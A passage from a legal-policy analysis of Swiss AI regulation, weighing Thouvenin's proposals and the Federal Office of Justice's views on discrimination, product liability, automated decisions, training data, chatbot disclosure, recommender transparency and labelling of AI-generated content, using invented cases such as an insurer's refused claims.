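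The opinion goes beyond neutral rules for public authorities. It recommends that they use only AI systems whose decisions people can understand, have staff check random samples of those decisions, and list the riskier systems in a public register. It suggests leaving the decision to a human in areas where an impact assessment shows a particularly high risk of discrimination. Unlike private companies, authorities have to give reasons for their decisions, which is hard when they use a system nobody can explain.

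The commissions published their own demands alongside the opinion. In EKF and EKR's *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), they call a general act indispensable. On several points they ask for more than the authors do:

- They want the non-discrimination principle in the Data Protection Act as well, in spite of the authors' objections.
- They urge the courts to treat discrimination as an infringement of personality, which the authors support but do not expect.
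- They want the general act to take account of intersectional discrimination.
- They want independent supervisory bodies with enough staff and money, and a permanent advisory board of academics and civil society.
- They consider mandatory tests before a system goes on the market, including tests for discrimination, a sensible option.

Combining the general act with the data protection principle makes good sense. The act outlined in the opinion would include an advice centre for companies and victims, but no authority that could investigate a lender. The data protection commissioner could do that. EKF and EKR base their demand for supervisory bodies on Article 26 of the AI Convention.

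However, the Convention is unlikely to lead to the general act. According to Braun Binder and colleagues, it requires Switzerland to make existing bans on discrimination effective for AI but doesn't require it to extend them. Since the Federal Council wants to make only the changes the Convention requires, its bill could leave the lender's customers with about the same protection they have now.

### When an AI system injures someone

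Liability is the least developed part of Thouvenin's proposal. Thouvenin and Volz list it among their five problem areas but concentrate on discrimination, data protection and transparency, where they see the greatest need for action. None of the five white papers listed in ITSL's *Diskriminierung* (2024) is about liability either. Braun Binder and Thouvenin give only an outline in their October 2024 slides. They want to apply the general rule on fault in Article 41 of the Code of Obligations and to amend the Product Liability Act and the liability rules for particular sectors.

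In another invented case, a robotic lawn mower that steers by camera injures a neighbour because its software fails to recognise her as a person. To win under Article 41, she must prove her damage, an unlawful act, a causal link and fault. Her injury is easy to prove, but fault is harder because the owner may have followed the instructions exactly. To hold the manufacturer responsible, she would have to show that its engineers trained or tested the software carelessly, and she has no access to their work.

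Under the Product Liability Act, she does not have to prove fault. She must show that the mower was less safe than people could reasonably expect and that this defect caused her injury. A mower that drives over a foot in plain view looks defective, whatever happened inside the software. But the manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the mower on the market, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences are awkward to apply to products that change through updates or further learning. The act also defines a product as a movable thing or electricity, so it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts. And because the act covers only injuries and damage to privately used property, someone who was wrongly refused a loan cannot claim under it.

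If a car had injured the neighbour, she would not need to find out whether the driver or the software made the mistake. The Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car liable without fault for injuries caused by its operation, and compulsory insurance pays. This supports Thouvenin's view that sector rules can work well, but no such rule covers lawn mowers. Parliament would have to decide for each product whether the danger justifies one.

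In the slides, Thouvenin does not say how the Product Liability Act should change. Switzerland could model the change on EU law, since the Swiss act of 1993 largely follows a 1985 directive that the EU replaced in 2024. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume it. These rules also apply to products without AI, so Switzerland could adopt them without giving up Thouvenin's principle of neutrality.

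For problems of proof, Braun Binder and Thouvenin list three remedies: the existing duty of parties to produce documents in court, new documentation duties in particular sectors, and a reversal of the burden of proof in selected cases. The duty to produce documents helps little if, for example, a robotic mower kept no record of its camera images. The manufacturer would have to build in logging beforehand, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Thouvenin's proposal therefore needs some of the preventive duties he criticises in the EU, although he would impose them only in sectors that need them.

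Reversing the burden of proof would help the neighbour even without a log, because missing evidence would then count against the manufacturer. But she would still have to pay for the lawsuit. Swiss courts can demand an advance on their fees, and the losing side usually pays the other side's costs. The free proceedings that Thouvenin and his co-authors propose would cover discrimination claims but not hers.

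## Automated decisions, model training and AI-generated content

The Federal Council wants to change Swiss law only where the AI Convention requires it. In his March 2026 article, Thouvenin concludes that the Convention requires very little of companies, but he still recommends several changes, most of them to the Data Protection Act.

### What the Convention requires of private parties

The Convention is meant to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Switzerland, fundamental rights generally bind the state and not private parties, and upholding the rule of law is the state's task alone. Thouvenin infers that the Convention calls for rules on private parties only where a fundamental right binds them directly or where their activity affects how democracy works. In his view, the only right that binds them directly is probably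 the right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value, though he notes that lawyers disagree. He also thinks that probably only the media and large communication platforms influence democracy enough to call for such rules.

On this reading, the Convention would be relevant to an insurer only if it used an algorithm to set salaries, not if it used one to reject claims.

The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) reads the Convention more broadly in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). It would apply the Convention between private parties wherever fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect. A right has indirect effect when lawmakers and courts must respect it in the rules that apply between private parties, as they do with privacy in data protection law. The office still sees limits, since a robotic mower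 that cuts only half the lawn or a smart fridge that sets the wrong temperature normally affects nobody's fundamental rights.

Thouvenin accepts that parliament must consider indirect effects, but only when it decides how to implement a requirement. The office also considers them when deciding whether a requirement exists. The office's reading fits the treaty better because the treaty requires states to address the risks that private use of AI poses to human rights, and a company can damage someone's privacy even if the constitutional right to privacy does not bind it. The office adds that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which obliges states to protect people in some private disputes, could widen the treaty's effect further.

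The office also doubts that voluntary measures would be enough, because Swiss law generally requires a statute for duties that restrict a company's economic freedom. Since the office is now responsible for the binding part of the government's plan, its reading may count for more than Thouvenin's. His narrow reading could also work against his proposals, because a government that wants to do only the minimum could cite it as a reason to leave them out.

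### An insurer's 1,000 refusals

Article 21 of the Data Protection Act covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal effect for someone or significantly affect them. A company that makes such a decision must inform the person. On request, it must also let her state her view and have a human review the decision. These duties do not apply if she expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and she got what she asked for.

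Under Article 25 she can also ask about the logic behind the decision. It is unclear what that means for a system that learned its own rules. Thouvenin and Volz argued in their 2024 article that the company should explain the goals it set for the system, the kinds of data that trained it, which of her data went into the decision and roughly how much weight they carried. In their view, the company need not reveal its algorithm or the exact causes of the result.

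Suppose an invented insurer refuses 1,000 claims, each important enough for Article 21. The number of customers with these rights depends on a single word in the act:

| How the insurer decided | Refusals | "Solely" automated | "Essentially" automated | "Partly" automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decided alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff approved the machine's decision without real review | 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
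| Staff decided themselves, using a score | 500 | 0 | 0 | up to 500 |
| Total covered | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | up to 1,000 |

Thouvenin thinks the present word "solely" is too narrow because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would reveal a mistake. People are more prone to it when they are under time pressure or have to justify departing from the suggestion. An employee's click on "approve" makes hardly any difference to the 450 customers in the second row.

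He has changed his mind about how far to extend the rules on automated decisions. He cites a 2020 article he wrote with Alfred Früh as one of the works that called for extending them to partly automated decisions. In *Transparenz*, a white paper published in July 2024, Thouvenin and Volz proposed covering "largely" automated decisions. Their longer article that year suggested, for example, deleting the word "solely". The act would then have covered any decision that rests on automated processing, and a court could have applied it to many of the 500 decisions that used a score.

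In 2026 Thouvenin prefers "essentially" automated to "solely" or "partly" automated. Lawyers currently read "solely" to exclude any decision in which a person helps to assess the substance. By the same logic, he argues, "partly" would cover any decision in which a machine contributed to the assessment, including many that people essentially make themselves. "Essentially" would add to the current rule those decisions in which a person takes part but contributes nothing that matters.

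The new wording is closer to the white paper than to the article, so it is more a correction than a reversal. It is also harder to apply than it looks in the table, because the insurer will be inclined to call its 450 approvals genuine reviews and an outsider cannot easily prove otherwise. Knowing how often staff depart from the machine's suggestions would help, though a low rate could also mean that the suggestions are good.

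Thouvenin has also become more sceptical about the duty itself. Private companies do not normally have to give reasons for their decisions or hear the other side, so he asks why they should have to say that a machine decided. He found no substantive reason for the duty in the government's explanation of the bill or in the parliamentary debates. Before any large extension of the duty, he wants research into whether people notice this information and find it useful.

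Companies usually comply through a general notice in their privacy policy, which most people do not read. Thouvenin considers this acceptable because anyone interested can look up whether the insurer automates decisions, then use the right of access to find out about her own case, free of charge and without giving reasons. He would grant the right to state one's view and obtain a human review only to those who have first used the right of access.

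This last proposal would undo much of the benefit of the new wording. A customer whose claim the insurer refused would have to find the notice, request information, wait for the answer and then ask for a review. Few of the 450 would complete all these steps. Studies showing that people ignore privacy policies do not show that they would ignore a sentence in the letter refusing their claim. Federal authorities already have to label their automated decisions, and an insurer could do the same at little cost.

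The Federal Office of Justice is more favourable to wider duties. It thinks extending them to partly automated decisions could help, for example by making discrimination easier to detect. It also reads the Convention's article on legal remedies as covering decisions that rest to a considerable extent on AI, even if a person makes the final decision, and concludes that parliament needs to act. Thouvenin finds no such requirement in the Convention. If the office is right, "essentially" may be too narrow, since staff probably relied heavily on the score in some of the 500 decisions that used one. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively. The office wants to monitor what that ruling means for Switzerland.

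### Training a model on old claims

The insurer now wants to train a fraud detection model on its old claims files. Its customers supplied those data to get their claims paid. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose that the person can recognise, and may use them only in ways compatible with that purpose. Thouvenin and Volz say that whether training is compatible depends on the individual case. They see little difficulty in using X-rays of broken bones to train a system that recognises broken bones, but say that using social media data to train a face recognition system would breach the principle.

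A breach is lawful if the company can justify it under Article 31 by consent, by a statute or by an overriding private or public interest. The insurer can hardly ask every former customer for consent, so it would rely on its own interest. Article 31(2)(e) recognises that such an interest may exist when someone processes data for purposes that do not relate to particular people, especially research, planning or statistics. Thouvenin thinks this includes training, because the developer wants a working model and not information about the people in the files. The provision sets three conditions:

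1. The developer must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows. If that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, it must take appropriate measures to prevent anyone from identifying the people concerned.
2. It may pass sensitive data, such as health data, to others only in a form that does not identify anyone. If that is impossible, it must ensure that the recipients use the data only for purposes unrelated to particular people.
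3. It may publish the results only in a form that does not identify anyone.

Thouvenin admits that these conditions do not quite suit AI models, though he believes developers can usually meet them. The third is the most awkward because personal data can sometimes be extracted from a model, so publishing the model might amount to publishing the data. In 2024 he and Volz replied that extraction usually takes great effort and that hardly anyone would bother. In 2026 he puts more responsibility on developers, who count as publishing the data if they failed to take suitable precautions.

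Even if the conditions are not met, Thouvenin thinks the developer's interest will usually prevail, because training has no consequences at all for the people concerned. This is true in the narrow sense that the insurer does not reopen anyone's claim by training a model. But if the finished model reveals a diagnosis from an old file, the training has affected that customer. The insurer may also use the model to examine the same customers' later claims. Thouvenin could answer that this is a separate use, to which the act applies again. That answer is weaker for a published model, which strangers can download and use for purposes the developer never intended.

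Training also reduces people's control over their data. The Federal Office of Justice derives from the constitution a right to decide whether, and for what purpose, others process information about you. Someone whose holiday photos helped to build a face recognition system has a reason to object even if the system never identifies her. The office therefore holds that whether there is an overriding interest must be decided case by case, depending on the interests involved and the kind of AI system. Thouvenin, by contrast, considers the law fairly clear.

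He would still like parliament to settle the matter by adding the training, validation and testing of AI models to the list of likely overriding interests in Article 31, provided the developer takes sufficient measures to prevent anyone from extracting the personal data. The 2024 version of the proposal did not include this condition, and suggested guidance from the data protection commissioner as an alternative. The condition addresses the most serious weakness in his claim that training has no consequences, but it does not address people's loss of control. Much would also depend on who checks the measures and how.

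Thouvenin points to a similar EU proposal to amend the GDPR so that developers could rely on a legitimate interest and, under certain conditions, use sensitive data.

A provision that names AI models is not technology-neutral in Thouvenin's sense. Parliament could instead refer to the development and testing of technical systems, provided that nobody uses the data to draw conclusions about particular people. Thouvenin puts legal certainty first here, and notably relaxes his principle for a rule that helps developers. This departure does less harm than a duty tied to AI would, because developers of other technologies could still rely on the general clause.

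### Chatbots and service robots

Thouvenin's proposal on chatbots, by contrast, has become technology-neutral. In 2024 he and Volz proposed a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, as an exception to technology neutrality. In 2026 he proposed applying the duty to any interaction with a machine, whether or not it uses AI.

If people can tell from the circumstances that they are dealing with a machine, as they can with a ticket machine, the operator does not have to do anything more. Otherwise, the operator should design the interaction so that they can tell. For example, a customer service chatbot with a human name and an AI-generated portrait could introduce itself as a chatbot at the start. The operator would have to give a separate notice only if such a design were impossible or made no sense.

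He reads the Convention narrowly and thinks it hardly requires this rule for private parties, since a chat with a company rarely affects equal pay or democracy. He supports the rule anyway because most people seem to want to know and the burden is small. The Federal Office of Justice also thinks parliament should act, although it notes that the Convention only obliges states to make an effort. It too would exempt obvious cases, and those where telling people would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in a criminal investigation.

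Thouvenin would put the duty in the Data Protection Act, next to the one on automated decisions. A chatbot usually processes personal data, and he says that with a little "juristischer Fantasie" (legal imagination) one can already derive the duty from that act. But a robot that serves food in a restaurant may need no personal data, and good data protection may even require its makers to design it to work without any. The act would then regulate something outside its subject. Thouvenin calls this unsatisfactory for the structure of the law, but he sees no other statute suited to a general rule.

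Because of this misfit, parliament would have to say whether the data protection commissioner, who supervises the processing of personal data, may also act against a robot that processes none.

### Why a platform shows a post

People may also want to know how a system reaches its results. The Convention requires transparency that suits the context and the risks. Its explanatory report distinguishes explainability (why a system produced a result) from interpretability (how it did so). A list of the factors the system used can help explain a result.

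Thouvenin opposes a general duty on companies to explain their AI systems. Such a duty would restrict their economic freedom and property rights, which include trade secrets, and he doubts that a general public interest could justify this. But he wants parliament to consider transparency rules for particular fields, such as medical devices, autonomous vehicles, drones and critical infrastructure.

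He sees a gap in the law for recommender systems, which platforms use to choose the posts and videos they show each user. Users can ask a platform which personal data it holds about them, but not how it ranks content. Article 21 does not apply, because a recommended video has no legal effect and does not significantly affect the user.

On 29 October 2025, the government published a preliminary draft of a Federal Act on Communication Platforms and Search Engines (KomPG) for consultation. It would require large platforms and search engines to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and the weight of each. A video platform might have to state, for example, that viewing time counts for more than the accounts a user follows. The rule would apply whether or not the system uses AI, and Thouvenin thinks it would satisfy the Convention on this point. Most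 users will not read these terms, but journalists and researchers will. The act was still a preliminary draft when Thouvenin wrote in March 2026.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Thouvenin has consistently opposed a general duty to label AI-generated content, mainly because he thinks expectations have changed. Such content was still fairly new when the states negotiated the Convention between 2022 and 2024. Now that so many people use AI to write and make images, he expects few people to assume that a text or picture comes from a human alone. He can imagine artists and writers voluntarily labelling purely human work, as makers of handmade goods do.

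He also thinks nobody could say exactly what needs a label, because people and AI systems create most of this content together. Copyright law has a similar problem, since it protects only human creations and lawyers cannot say how much a person must contribute. Authors are therefore unsure whether copyright protects their work, but under a labelling duty they would be unsure whether they were breaking the law. In their white paper, Thouvenin and Volz added that the duty would fail in the most important cases, because someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people will not label it, or will remove the label.

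The Federal Office of Justice is more open to labels. It notes that Swiss law contains no general duty to label AI-generated content and that introducing one could be appropriate to help people recognise such content. It mentions watermarks embedded by the AI system as an option, if the technology is available and works. A watermark partly answers Thouvenin's objections, because the system adds it automatically, without relying on the user's honesty. But users can still remove it, and it would also mark a lot of harmless content.

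Thouvenin replies that the Convention requires states to make AI-generated content identifiable where this suits the risk, but does not prescribe general labelling. He argues that the danger to democracy comes from deception, not from the use of AI. In 2024 he and Volz relied on public education and on the Swiss Press Council's rules for the media. In 2026 he still trusts the Press Council, but he now wants the law to require large platforms to label inauthentic content that is politically or socially relevant.

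Suppose someone uploads a fake video in which a politician appears to admit to taking bribes. Under the proposal, the platform's terms would require the uploader to label it. If anyone reported the video, the platform would have to check whether it was authentic and label it if it was not, but it would not have to search for such videos itself. The platform would have the same duty for a video faked by ordinary editing.

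The draft KomPG contains no labelling duty, and Thouvenin wants to add one. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labelling as one of several measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. Thouvenin's duty would cover less content than the EU provision, but it would be compulsory.

This rule is better than a general label because it focuses on the content most likely to mislead voters. But if the fake video appears the evening before a vote, many people may have seen it before the platform has checked a report. Thouvenin's argument about changing expectations does not remove this danger, since people who know that videos can be fake still cannot tell which ones are.

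He admits that "politically or socially relevant" is very broad, but accepts this because a label is a mild measure. He expects platforms to label content when in doubt, and considers that harmless or even desirable. But it would harm a politician or journalist whose genuine video was labelled inauthentic. The proposal also covers AI-generated false reports of election fraud. To label those, a platform has to judge whether a claim is true, which is much harder than detecting a manipulated video. Parliament would need to give people a quick way to challenge a label.
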